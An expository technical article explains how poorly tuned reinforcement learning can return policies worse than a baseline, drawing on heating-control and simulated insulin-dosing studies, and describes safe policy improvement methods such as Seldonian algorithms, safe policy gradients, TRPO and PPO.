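# How mis-tuned reinforcement learning produces policies worse than its baseline, and what can guarantee against it

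## Baseline policies, hyperparameters and what a performance guarantee says

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical rewards how to act in a series of situations. People often apply it where a rule already makes the decisions, such as a thermostat schedule that runs the heating or a physician's rule that sets a patient's insulin dose. The rule in use before learning is the baseline policy. A standard algorithm returns the policy it estimates to be best, without comparing that policy with the baseline. If the estimates are poor, the new policy can be worse than the old one, which a software engineer would call a regression.

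Estimates go wrong for reasons including scarce data, faulty sensors and a changed environment. Whoever runs the algorithm controls another source of error, the settings chosen before learning starts.

### A house with two controllers

Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, ran a learned heating controller for a month in an occupied 1920s house in Indiana. Each hour, the controller received the state, a description of the present situation that consisted of the indoor temperature, the electricity drawn for heating, and forecasts of outdoor temperature and sunshine. It then chose an action, which reached the heat pump as a thermostat setting. The reward was in effect the negative of the total cost of electricity, peak demand and discomfort. Discomfort cost $3 for every hour spent one degree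 Celsius away from the temperature the occupants wanted. At the study's electricity price of $0.15 per kilowatt-hour, one such hour reduced the reward as much as using 20 kilowatt-hours.

A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action a in each state s. A fixed schedule is a policy too, one that gives a single action probability 1. The return is the total reward collected over a run, often with later rewards discounted:

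G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The performance of a policy, J(π), is the expected return when that policy is in charge of the true environment, averaged over the weather, the occupants' habits and any randomness in the policy itself. Nobody observes J directly. It has to be estimated, and most of the trouble starts there.

The baseline policy in Indiana was a constant thermostat setting, and most buildings use something similarly simple. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues, 2026) mentions proportional-integral controllers (which correct in proportion to the present and accumulated error), heating curves and hand-written rules, and says that commercial learned controllers hardly exist.

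The learned policy used less energy than the baseline but probably had the lower J. Its energy use was 20.9% lower after correction for the weather, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 2.6% to 38.3%. However, it kept the house at 18.3 °C on average, against 19.9 °C under the baseline and a preferred average of 19.5 °C, and an occupant reported discomfort on the second day. By a rough calculation with the reward's own prices, an average shortfall of 1.2 °C costs at least $86 a day. A steady 20 °C would cost $36, because it misses the occupants' schedule (18 °C for six hours at night, 20 °C otherwise) by 12 degree-hours. On the cold day for which the researchers give figures, the learned controller saved only 13.5 kilowatt-hours, worth about $2.

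This calculation is rough because it assumes the baseline held exactly 20 °C, and the two controllers ran in different winters. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of any one setting. The researchers suspected uninformative data and a mismatch between the heating the controller planned and what the thermostat delivered. Still, the case shows how a policy can look better than its baseline on one measure but be worse in J.

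### Learning while acting, and learning from a log

In online learning, the agent learns from the data its own actions produce, so its mistakes affect the occupants while it learns. The Indiana controller learned this way, updating once a day except on the first day, when it updated every two hours and kept the house quite cold.

In batch reinforcement learning, also called offline reinforcement learning, the algorithm receives a fixed log and produces one policy, which then goes into service. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) defines the task in the usual way, as maximising J(π) using only a dataset of recorded transitions (state, action, reward, next state), with no further interaction. This spares the occupants the experiments, but it also means the algorithm can't try actions to see how well they work. A new policy may favour actions that rarely appear in the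 log, and the value estimates for those actions are extrapolations. Because each state's estimated value depends on the estimated values of the states that follow, an error in one estimate spreads to others.

Coverage is how well a log represents the situations a new policy would encounter and the actions it would take. Before it went live, the Indiana controller had learned only to copy the existing control, using a month of logged data. The thermostat setting barely changed in that log, so the log held little evidence of how the house responds when the setting changes.

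The policy that collected the data is the behaviour policy. Often it is also the baseline, and Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, use the two names for the same thing. They can come apart. An engineer may pool logs from several older controllers and want to beat only the current one. In other cases nobody has a written record of the behaviour policy at all: Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, cite dialogue systems, pharmaceutical tests and crop management, where data collection happens under human supervision, and they reconstruct the policy from the log. (Some learning methods subtract a reference value, also called a "baseline", from the return to reduce noise. It has no connection with the baseline policy.)

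Training in simulation combines the two arrangements. Manjavacas and colleagues trained their agents online in a computer model of a house near Madrid, over 200 simulated winters, and then installed the best one in the real house without further learning. For the occupants, this resembles the batch case because they only experience the finished policy.

### Settings that the algorithm does not learn

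A hyperparameter is a setting that someone chooses before learning begins, rather than one the algorithm learns. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) lists the hyperparameters for one of its two learned controllers, including a learning rate of 0.0003, a batch size of 64, a discount factor of 0.99 and a coefficient of 0.01 that encourages randomness in the choice of actions.

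Three hyperparameters matter most for regressions, and Q-learning, one of the oldest algorithms in the field, is a convenient place to see them. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each transition to a new state s′ it makes the correction

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ].

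The bracket is the gap between the old estimate and a fresh one.

- The step size α, or learning rate, sets how far one update moves the estimate, or in other algorithms the parameters of the policy.
- Granularity is how finely the function approximator, the component that stores the estimates, can tell situations apart, from a few coarse temperature bands to a large neural network.
- The exploration rate is how often the agent departs from the action it currently thinks best.

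A hyperparameter is mis-tuned when its value doesn't suit the problem, whether or not anyone could have known. Good values vary from problem to problem, so people search for them. The Indiana team tried learning rates of 0.05, 0.005 and 0.0005, each with two values of a second setting, and kept the combination that best reproduced the old controller's heating power. Some of the other combinations predicted the indoor temperature better, but they appeared to underestimate the heating's effect. The choice among the six combinations therefore depended on which measure the team used, and neither measure was J.

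### The guarantee

Write D for the data, a for the algorithm, a(D) for the policy it returns and π₀ for the baseline policy. A performance guarantee is a proof that

Pr( J(a(D)) ≥ J(π₀) ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The user picks δ, say 0.05. Learning under such a guarantee is called safe policy improvement. Brunskill (2019) states the inequality in this form in *Lecture 15*, a Stanford course lecture adapted from slides by the computer scientist Philip Thomas, and stresses that both D and a(D) are random variables.

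The probability is therefore over the data. Suppose a thousand identical houses each have their own log from the same old controller, and the algorithm runs once per house with δ = 0.05. One should expect no more than about fifty houses to end up with a policy worse than the baseline. For any one house, the returned policy is either at least as good as the baseline or it is not, and the owner does not know which. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, accordingly treat "this policy is safe" as a statement about what the data justify believing rather than a property of the policy.

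The inequality compares average performance, so a policy can satisfy it and still leave the house freezing on a particular night if it makes up the loss on others. Brunskill lists performance on a single run as a separate problem. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) also distinguishes the performance guarantee from a safety guarantee, which it obtains by blocking actions that could lead to states known to be unsafe. The Indiana team used a simple rule of the same general kind, which forbade any thermostat setting below 17 °C. Any error in the reward also carries over to J. If $3 per degree-hour misprices the occupants' comfort, a policy can satisfy the inequality and still make them worse off.

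Some guarantees use a minimum other than the baseline's true performance. Thomas and colleagues let the user choose any minimum. In their experiments, they set it to an estimate of the baseline's performance, so it is only as accurate as that estimate. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) allows a small loss ζ, so the new policy need only reach J(π₀) − ζ.

An algorithm can always satisfy the inequality by ignoring the data and returning π₀. Then J(a(D)) = J(π₀) every time, and the guarantee holds even for δ = 0. The inequality therefore sets a minimum for performance but doesn't guarantee improvement. Useful algorithms depart from the baseline when the evidence allows it and otherwise keep it, an outcome that Thomas and colleagues label "No Solution Found". On a standard test problem, in which an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley, the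 most cautious version of their method never changed the policy when it had only 50 recorded runs to learn from.

Thomas and colleagues also require the guarantee to hold "regardless of how any hyperparameters are tuned", which is the important clause for mis-tuning. A bad step size can then prevent an improvement, but it cannot raise the chance of a regression above δ. The guarantee covers only settings fixed in advance. Someone who runs the algorithm under twenty settings on one log and keeps the best-looking result has in effect run a different algorithm, which needs its own proof.

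### Convergence is a different promise

The classical theory of reinforcement learning mostly offers results about the limit. The best known concerns Q-learning; *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) restates it and *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (2021) proves it from first principles. Suppose that there are finitely many states and actions, that rewards are bounded, that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and that the step sizes used for each state-action pair satisfy

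Σ αₜ = ∞ and Σ αₜ² < ∞.

Then the estimates converge, with probability 1, to the true values of acting optimally.

The infinite sum lets the updates move an estimate any distance, so they can correct a bad starting value. The finite sum of squares makes the steps shrink fast enough for random noise to die out. Step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet both conditions, because their sum grows without limit while their squares add up to about 1.64. A constant step size of 0.1 fails the condition on squares, so the estimates never stop fluctuating. Practitioners commonly use constant step sizes anyway, because schedules that meet both conditions tend to learn slowly or need a lot of tuning.

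The theorem guarantees nothing about the policy after a finite amount of data. Replacing the first million step sizes with zero in any schedule that meets both conditions leaves the infinite sum infinite and the finite sum finite, so the theorem still applies. But after those million steps, which is 114 years of heating at one decision an hour, the learner still has the arbitrary estimates it began with.

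In the batch setting, the theorem stops applying at an earlier point, because it requires every action to be tried infinitely often and the log is finite. An engineer can replay the log until the estimates settle, but they settle on values for the environment as recorded in the log, including its gaps and chance results. The theorem also assumes a table with a separate entry for every state and action. Indoor temperature varies continuously, so a table can't list every value, and the theorem doesn't cover a neural network that shares parameters across states.

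Some theoretical results bound the number of steps an algorithm needs to come close to the optimum with high probability, but these bounds are usually far too large to protect anyone in practice. A performance guarantee requires only that the policy about to be deployed be no worse than the one it replaces. This is a much weaker requirement than optimality, so meeting it with a realistic amount of data is conceivable.

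### Three views of the remedy

Researchers disagree about how to prevent a new policy from performing worse than the baseline. The most common practice is to tune carefully and test before deployment. Manjavacas and colleagues, for example, searched over settings in simulation and installed only the best agent. Thomas and colleagues would require a new policy to pass a statistical test before it replaces the old one. In *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017) instead keep the new policy close to the baseline and use the baseline's choices wherever uncertainty is high.

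## The insulin-dosing study in which the problem was stated

The warning about step size, granularity and exploration rate comes from a study of insulin dosing. In *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues asked whether a learning algorithm could adjust the doses of a person with type 1 diabetes without making the treatment worse. Thomas had also co-written the 2015 paper on testing new policies before use. The method in that paper guarded against a drop in total return, whereas the 2017 method lets the user choose which outcome must not get worse.

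### The dosing rule and the doctor's range

People with type 1 diabetes produce too little insulin, the hormone that moves sugar out of the blood, so they inject it before meals. Too small a dose leaves blood sugar high, which does harm over the long term. Too large a dose makes it low, which can cause confusion, coma or death. The usual rule for the dose is

injection = (blood glucose − target) / CF + meal size / CR

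with blood glucose in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), meal size in grams of carbohydrate and the injection in insulin units. CR, the carbohydrate ratio, is the number of grams that one unit covers. CF, the correction factor, is how far one unit brings blood glucose down. Smaller values of either mean larger doses.

Suppose the target is 108 mg/dL and a patient at 158 is about to eat 60 grams of carbohydrate. With CR = 10 and CF = 12.5, the dose is 4 + 6 = 10 units. With CR = 8.5 and CF = 10, the dose is about 12 units. For the simulated patient in the study, the first pair of values is close to the best possible, and the second causes frequent low blood sugar.

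Good values differ from person to person. A diabetologist makes an educated guess and revises it at visits every three to six months, but in some countries patients can't see a specialist that often. Researchers are therefore interested in an algorithm that learns the values from a patient's own records.

In the experiment, the doctor specifies a range, with CR between 8.5 and 11 and CF between 10 and 15. Each day the patient uses a pair of values drawn uniformly at random from that range. This random choice is both the baseline policy and the behaviour policy, and the daily variation gives the log its coverage. The range includes near-optimal values, around CR = 10, and dangerous ones, around CR = 8.5.

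The patient was "adult#003" in T1DMS, a simulator of human metabolism, and ate three meals a day of random size at random times. The US Food and Drug Administration first accepted the simulator in 2008 as a substitute for animal trials of automated insulin control, according to *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*.

The reward penalises any departure from a blood glucose of 6 mmol/L (about 108 mg/dL), and penalises low readings twice as heavily. For a reading g in mmol/L,

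r = −(g − 6)² / 5 if g < 6, and r = −(g − 6)² / 10 if g ≥ 6.

The penalty is therefore 0.8 for a reading of 4 and 0.4 for a reading of 8. A second score is the same for low readings and zero for all others, so it measures only low blood sugar.

### The claim about hyperparameters

Thomas and colleagues argue that standard reinforcement learning is unsafe here because it gives no meaningful guarantee about its results. Their examples of hyperparameters are the step size, the exploration rate and "the granularity of function approximators used to estimate the value function" (the learner's table or network of estimated returns). They write that if these are set poorly, the algorithm "might often produce policies" that are "significantly worse than the initial policy proposed by the diabetologist".

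"Might often" hedges a strong claim, and they give no failure rate with it. They add that even a well-tuned algorithm may try values of CR and CF that cause more low blood sugar while it searches for better ones. If that is right, good tuning can at most protect the patient from a bad final policy, not from low blood sugar during the search.

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues published a revised account in *Science* in 2019, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*. In the supplement, they drop the "might" and write that reinforcement learning algorithms are sensitive to their hyperparameters and "often return policies that decrease the expected return", because of chance in the data or imperfect tuning. They also list more hyperparameters and replace "granularity" with the choice of representation for the policy and the value function. They cite a standard textbook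 for the sensitivity.

### Two algorithms that differ in one step

The experiment compared two batch algorithms. Each received a log covering some number of days and could choose among 27 candidate policies. Each candidate was a rectangle inside the doctor's range of CR and CF, with a quarter of that range's area, and the 27 varied in shape and position.

The comparator estimated each candidate's expected return and selected the candidate with the highest estimate. It used importance sampling, which reweights outcomes logged under one policy to estimate the performance of another. Because the candidates and the doctor's range are all uniform, the estimate is the average return over only the days whose values of CR and CF fell inside the candidate's rectangle. A 20-day log provides about five such days per candidate. Thomas and colleagues reduced the noise somewhat by using predictions from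 a simulated patient who was similar, but not identical, to adult#003.

The constrained algorithm made the same estimates, but it first used a confidence bound based on Student's t-test to discard any candidate that it could not show to be at least as good as the doctor's range at avoiding low blood sugar. If no candidate was left, it returned No Solution Found and the doctor's range stayed in use. The permitted probability of a harmful change was δ = 0.05. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms built around such a limit Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. UMass Amherst's *AI Safety* website explains that the doctor only has to recognise low blood sugar in a record, not know which values of CR and CF would cause it.

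### What happened in 200 trials

Thomas and colleagues ran 200 trials. The comparison method changed the policy in every trial, and with short logs it often picked a range that caused more low blood sugar than the doctor's range did. Its rate of harmful changes fell to 5% or less with about 75 days of data.

The constrained algorithm made no harmful change in any trial. With little data, this was mostly because it left the policy unchanged. It occasionally returned a new policy after one month of data, frequently did so from roughly 100 to 150 days, and almost always did so at 180 days.

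With no failures in 200 trials at a given log length, the true failure rate is below about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. This is better than the 5% the algorithm was designed for, partly because of the noise reduction. Without it, the constrained algorithm sometimes made low blood sugar more common, though still with a probability well below 0.05.

The guarantee delayed treatment changes: the constrained algorithm began to act only between days 100 and 150, although the comparator had become fairly reliable by day 75. A doctor could not have avoided this delay by switching to the comparator on day 75, because with one real patient and one log, the doctor could not have checked that 75 days was enough. The researchers could check because they were able to run the resulting policies on the simulated patient for as long as they liked. In the 2019 results the delay had more or less disappeared, since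 the constrained algorithm also began to return changes frequently at about 75 days.

### Other constraints and other patients

The 2017 experiment used a single patient. Thomas and colleagues defended this by arguing that one example is enough to show that a standard algorithm can do harm and that a constrained one can work with a realistic amount of data. That is fair for those two claims, but one patient gives little evidence of how common either result is.

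The constraint also covered only low blood sugar, so it allowed both algorithms to increase the time the patient spent with high blood sugar, as they did in the 2019 results. The main experiment therefore had no performance guarantee.

In 2019 Thomas and colleagues partly filled both gaps with further experiments, using 32 trials where the main one had used 200:

- They put the constraint on expected return itself, which makes it a performance guarantee. The comparator sometimes returned a policy worse than the doctor's range. The constrained algorithm stayed within its 5% limit.
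- They constrained the time spent below 70 mg/dL. This took more data than the original constraint, probably because it ignores how low a reading is and registers nothing at all above the threshold.
- They constrained the time spent above 180 mg/dL, and the algorithm answered No Solution Found in every trial. This was the right answer, since each of the 27 candidates would have either broken the constraint or lowered the expected return.
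- They gave adult#003 a much worse starting range (CR from 20 to 30, CF from 5 to 10), and the constrained algorithm then reduced both low and high blood sugar.

They also repeated the comparison on all ten simulated adults, keeping the original starting range even though it suited some of them badly. The comparator often made harmful changes, but the constrained algorithm's failure rate stayed under 5% for every patient and every constraint.

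Thirty-two trials is not many for checking a 5% limit. An algorithm with a true failure rate of 5% would have no failures in 32 trials about 19% of the time. The consistency across ten patients and four constraints is better evidence than any single curve.

All of these results come from simulation. The 2019 study used version 3.2 of the simulator. *Towards the Integration of an Islet-Based Biosensor in Closed-Loop Therapies* points out that this version leaves out the daily rhythm in how strongly the body responds to insulin, which can make simulations of several meals less meaningful. The dosing rule also ignores insulin still active from earlier injections. Thomas and colleagues say neither algorithm is meant for direct clinical use.

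### The failures did not come from mis-tuning

The experiment doesn't test the claim about the three hyperparameters, because the comparator has none of them. It has no step size because it doesn't learn by successive updates, and it has no value function whose granularity could be wrong because it averages the returns of whole days. It also has no exploration rate, because the doctor's range fixed the variation before learning began. Thomas and colleagues made the claim in 2017 and again in 2019, but they didn't run a learner at good and bad settings against the doctor's policy in either year.

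The comparator went wrong because it ranked the candidates by very noisy estimates. The day-to-day variation in a patient's return is large compared with the difference in return between good and bad values of CR and CF. The researchers simulated 500 days for every pair of values to map the expected return. An average over five days can easily rank a bad candidate first, and choosing the highest of 27 such averages favours whichever candidate was lucky.

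The reward does not explain these failures, although it allows some extra low blood sugar in exchange for a large enough reduction in high blood sugar. More data made the failures rare, which would not have happened if the reward had favoured the wrong policy. For this patient, the reward and the constraint also largely agreed. In the 2019 analysis, every candidate that raised the expected return, J, also increased the time with high blood sugar, and within the doctor's range a change that increases one extreme reduces the other. A candidate that caused more low blood sugar therefore lowered J, the comparator's own objective.

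Thomas and colleagues list as an advantage of their constrained algorithm that the user has to set only the definition of a bad outcome and the value of δ. This is true for the user, but someone still had to choose the 27 candidates and the similar patient used for noise reduction before looking at the log.

### The earlier study that did have these settings

Thomas and colleagues took their set-up from Bastani's master's thesis, *Model-Free Intelligent Diabetes Management Using Machine Learning* (2014). Bastani trained several algorithms on simulated patients, and these learners did have step sizes, value functions and exploration settings. One was Sarsa, which is closely related to Q-learning but updates each estimate towards the value of the action it actually takes next.

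Bastani compared two configurations of Sarsa. The first divided blood glucose, meal size and dose into a fine table of 3,000 entries, and each meal updated a single entry. Its step size was 0.3 and its discount factor 0.99. The second used 100 overlapping coarse grids, so that the outcome of one meal also changed the estimates for similar meals and doses. Its step size was 0.001 and its discount factor 0.1. After nearly 15,000 meals, which would take more than 13 years at three meals a day, the average reward over the latest 200 meals was 15.9 for the first configuration and 18.3 for the second. The first had still not caught up after 85,000 meals.

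So the settings of a dosing algorithm can matter a great deal. The comparison can't show which setting was responsible, because the step size, granularity and discount factor all changed together, and each configuration had only one run. It also didn't include a doctor's policy, so it doesn't show whether the worse configuration would have done worse than that policy.

The slow simulator limited Bastani's search for better settings, and the thesis reports trying only a handful of randomly picked values. Because some doses could injure the patient, Bastani explored only doses within a few units of the one that currently looked best, rather than using the common method of occasionally picking any available action.

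## How the step size can make a policy worse

Bastani's comparison could not isolate the effect of the step size, but for one large family of algorithms a short calculation can.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the parameters θ of a policy directly, whereas Q-learning adjusts value estimates. The parameters might be a few numbers in a formula that turns indoor temperature into a heating level, or the billions of weights in a language model. The gradient g = ∇J(θ) points in the direction in which performance rises fastest, and its length ‖g‖ is the slope in that direction. Each update moves the parameters along it:

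θ ← θ + αg.

### How far a step can safely go

The gradient describes J only at the current θ. Further along, the slope may flatten and then turn downwards. How soon this can happen depends on the curvature of J, the rate at which its slope changes. Suppose the curvature is nowhere more than L. At the start of the step, J rises by ‖g‖² per unit of α. That rate can fall by at most L‖g‖² per unit of α, and adding it up over the whole step gives

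J(θ + αg) − J(θ) ≥ α‖g‖² − (L/2)α²‖g‖².

The term α‖g‖² would be the gain if the slope stayed constant, and the subtracted term is the most that curvature can reduce that gain. The right-hand side is positive only for α below 2/L and is largest at α = 1/L, where the guaranteed gain is ‖g‖²/(2L).

Suppose a policy with parameter θ has performance J(θ) = 1 − θ², which is highest at θ = 0 and has curvature L = 2 everywhere. The baseline policy has θ = 0.5, so its performance is 0.75 and the gradient is −1.

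| Step size α | θ after one step | J after one step | J after two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1.5 | −1 | 0 | −3 |

With α = 1, the policy jumps from one side of the peak to the other forever and never improves. With α = 1.5, each step takes it further from the peak, even though the gradient is exact and always points towards the peak.

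A step larger than 2/L is not guaranteed to improve the policy, but it won't necessarily make it worse. L is an upper bound on the curvature everywhere, and the curvature along a particular step may be much lower. L may also be higher than the maximum curvature. For example, if we knew only that the curvature of this J was at most 20, we could guarantee improvement only for steps below 0.1, yet a step of 0.5 reaches the best policy in one update.

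Loose limits are normal in reinforcement learning. Papini, Pirotta and Restelli (2019), in *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients*, derived values of L for common types of policy that choose actions at random. One type draws each action from a normal distribution whose mean is a weighted sum of the state's features. For this type, a tighter formula that Papini and colleagues adopted in the 2022 version is

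L = 2M²R / (σ²(1 − γ)²),

where M limits the size of the features, R is the largest possible reward in absolute value, σ is the standard deviation of the actions and γ is the discount factor. If M, R and σ are all 1 and γ is 0.9, L is 200 and the assured range ends at a step size of 0.01. With γ = 0.99, L is 20,000 and the range ends at 0.0001. Halving σ makes L four times as large, so a policy that varies its actions less needs smaller steps.

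The 2019 formula gives L as about 1,346 when γ = 0.9. The tighter formula therefore made the guaranteed range of step sizes almost seven times wider for the same problem. Papini and colleagues leave the constants for neural-network policies to future work. They say L could be estimated from data, which would lose the guarantee, but they expect the method to remain safe in practice.

### When the gradient is only an estimate

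*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) uses the same kind of curvature bound to prove that one update can both raise the return and lower a measure of risk. The proof assumes exact gradients. In practice, a learner has to estimate the gradient from a batch of N episodes, and a bad estimate can make a good step size harmful. In the example above, a step of 0.5 reaches the peak. If an unlucky batch gave a gradient of +1 instead of −1, the same step would take θ to 1, where J is 0.

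Papini and colleagues account for this error. Let ĝ be the estimate, and suppose that it lies within ε/√N of the true gradient with probability at least 1 − δ. If ‖ĝ‖ is larger than ε/√N, then with the same probability

J(θ + αĝ) − J(θ) ≥ α‖ĝ‖(‖ĝ‖ − ε/√N) − (L/2)α²‖ĝ‖².

The step size with the largest assured gain is now

α = (1/L)(1 − ε/(√N‖ĝ‖)).

Suppose ε is 10 and the estimated gradient has length 1. With 10,000 episodes the best step is 0.9/L, close to the value for an exact gradient. With 400 episodes it is 0.5/L, and with 100 it is zero. At that point the possible error is as large as the estimate, so the true gradient may be zero, and with fewer episodes it may point the opposite way. No positive step is then certain to help, so the only safe choice is to leave the policy unchanged, which is the policy-gradient counterpart of returning No Solution Found.

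Stopping there is inconvenient for a system meant to run by itself, so Papini and colleagues vary the batch size instead. Their algorithm, Safe Policy Gradient, fixes α at 1/(2L) and collects episodes until N reaches 4ε²/‖ĝ‖². This combination gives the largest guaranteed gain per episode. In the example, it takes 400 episodes. The gradient shrinks as the policy approaches a peak, and when the gradient's length falls to 0.1, the algorithm needs 40,000 episodes.

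The algorithm allows a failure probability of δ/(k(k + 1)) at update k, and these probabilities add up to no more than δ over any number of updates. So with probability at least 1 − δ, no policy in the sequence is worse than the one before it. If learning starts from the baseline policy, then with the same probability, neither the final policy nor any policy the occupants or patients experience during learning is worse than the baseline.

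The guarantee makes learning slow. In *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients*, one test used a control problem with a single state variable and ten decisions per episode. L was about 200, so the step size was 0.0025. Performance rose steadily, as the theory predicted, but the runs lasted up to ten million episodes. In another test, which involved balancing a pole on a moving cart, an ordinary policy-gradient algorithm with no guarantee also showed no significant drops. It used a similarly cautious step size and 100 episodes per batch. The paper takes this as a sign that the guaranteed settings were still too cautious, and says that the constants behind them "can be very large".

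### Limiting the change in the policy

Sham Kakade and John Langford had proposed a different kind of step in 2002. Their method, conservative policy iteration, takes the current policy π and a candidate π⁺ that looks better, and mixes them:

new policy = (1 − α)π + απ⁺.

In every state, the new policy follows the candidate with probability α and the old policy otherwise. If a thermostat makes one decision an hour and α is 0.02, it follows the candidate about once every two days.

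The guarantee uses the advantage of an action, which is how much higher the expected return is if the policy takes that action once and then goes back to its usual behaviour. Let Ā be the candidate's average advantage over the states that the old policy visits, and let A_max be its largest expected advantage, in absolute value, in any state. In the form that Papini and colleagues give, the bound is

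J(new) − J(π) ≥ αĀ/(1 − γ) − 2α²γA_max / ((1 − γ)²(1 − α)).

It has the same form as the curvature bound, a gain proportional to α minus a penalty that grows roughly with α². The penalty grows with the square because the advantages correctly describe a single departure from the old policy. They can be wrong only when the candidate acts at least twice, since its first action may lead to states where its second is a bad choice.

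The bound guarantees improvement only for very small changes to the policy. If γ = 0.9, Ā = 0.1 and A_max = 0.2, for example, the gain is α and the penalty is 36α²/(1 − α), so improvement is certain only if α is below 1/37, about 2.7%. This also assumes that the advantages are correct, and errors in approximating values can make them wrong.

John Schulman and colleagues developed the idea into trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) in 2015. TRPO measures the distance between two policies by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical probability distributions and grows as they diverge. The theory behind it covers any pair of policies that act at random, not only mixtures. It keeps the estimated gain from the earlier bound and subtracts

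(2γR/(1 − γ)³) × (largest KL divergence in any state).

With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, the multiplier is 1,800. A KL divergence of 0.01 then gives a penalty of 18, although returns in such a problem can only lie between −10 and 10. TRPO therefore drops the theoretical penalty. It maximises the estimated gain subject to a user-chosen limit on the average divergence over sampled states, instead of the largest divergence at any state. Papini and colleagues call TRPO very efficient but write that it "cannot be considered safe".

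Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, is simpler still. For each recorded action, it calculates the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one, and its objective stops improving once that ratio moves past a set range, often 0.8 to 1.2. If an action with a probability of 10% turned out well, raising the probability to 12% improves the objective, but raising it further does not.

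PPO keeps the estimated gain and the aim of staying near the old policy, but it drops the bound. It clips the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one, but this does not force the ratio to stay within the clipping range. Because the parameters are shared, an update that responds to one action can push the probability of another well outside its range, and a clipped action contributes no gradient to bring it back. Clipping also has no effect on the first update after data collection, when every ratio is exactly 1, so a step size that is too large can make the policy worse in that one update.

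### Cliffs in the return

A small change in a policy's parameters can cause a large change in its behaviour. Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026), in *Zero Collapse*, studied this in a simulated auction where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. A rival's bid set the winning threshold at 5. The best policy bids just above 5, but any bid below 5 earns nothing, so lowering the bid slightly can lose the entire payoff.

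The learner drew its bids from a normal distribution with an initial mean of 10 and standard deviation of 0.5. If the standard deviation stays at 0.5, a policy with a mean bid of 6 wins about 98% of auctions, while one with a mean of 4 wins about 2%. A step that overshoots from 6 to 4 therefore loses nearly all the income.

Kumar and colleagues report three runs of REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, at each of three fixed step sizes, and it failed at all three sizes. At 10⁻⁷, all three runs improved briefly and then collapsed to almost zero reward, out of a possible 25. At 10⁻⁶, two runs collapsed and the third stayed low, and at 10⁻⁵ none reached a useful reward. An algorithm that also learned value estimates improved substantially at 10⁻⁸ before all three of its runs collapsed. At 10⁻⁹ it learned slowly and did not collapse within the 500 rounds of training, but it might have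 collapsed with more training.

Each update moves the parameters by the step size times the length of the gradient, so even these small step sizes can produce large moves. A step size of 10⁻⁷ with a gradient of length ten million moves the parameters by one unit. Kumar and colleagues therefore tried dividing each update by the length of the gradient, so that no update could exceed a fixed distance. With this change, REINFORCE kept a high reward over 1,000 rounds in every run. Some runs of the other algorithm still collapsed, partly because its value estimates were badly wrong near the threshold. The limit also applies to the parameters rather than the bids, so it restricts changes in behaviour only indirectly.

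In this study, the collapsed policies were probably not much worse than the initial policy. A maximum of 25 over five auctions at a price of about 5 implies that each win is worth about 10, so the initial bids of around 10 roughly broke even. But the collapsed policies lost what they had learned, which would still be a regression for a company that had already deployed the improved policy.

Randomness in the policy smooths cliffs in J, because J averages over many actions. This is why the formula for L has σ² in the denominator and gives no finite limit for a policy that always takes the same action in the same state. Block, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, show how rough J can be for such policies. They trained neural networks to imitate an expert controller of a simulated walking robot. The networks' imitation error fell smoothly, but their return over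 1,000 time steps varied widely, even between consecutive updates, because the effects of tiny differences in the weights grew over the course of a walk.

Block and colleagues were studying imitation, so their updates did not use a reward. But the roughness is a property of J, so a reward-driven learner with a similar policy would face it too. Smaller step sizes and larger batches reduced the swings but slowed training. Averaging the weights over recent updates worked about as well, with almost no drawbacks.

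### Why a learner may not recover

In the quadratic example, the gradient is still usable after the learner overshoots, and a smaller step would let it recover. An online learner whose performance drops sharply may have no usable gradient. REINFORCE multiplies each recorded action's contribution to the gradient estimate by the return that followed it. If every bid in a batch loses, every return is zero and so is the estimated gradient. In the auction, each batch contained 250 bids. With a mean bid of 4, about six of them would still win, but with a mean of 3 there would be roughly one win in 126 batches.

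A bad policy therefore collects data that are less useful for learning a better one. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) supports this with 910 training runs on small language models under thirteen set-ups, with learning rates from a quarter to four times the usual value. It found that in every set-up, the number of successful groups of attempts explained the results better than the number of problems or of attempts.

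When successes are rare, the result of training depends heavily on luck. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a language model was trained on school mathematics with a prompt that initially produced about 0.6 correct answers per 256. After 80 updates, two runs that differed only in their random seed had accuracies of 8.9% and 1.3%. If someone notices that a run has collapsed, an operator who saved the earlier parameters can restore them.

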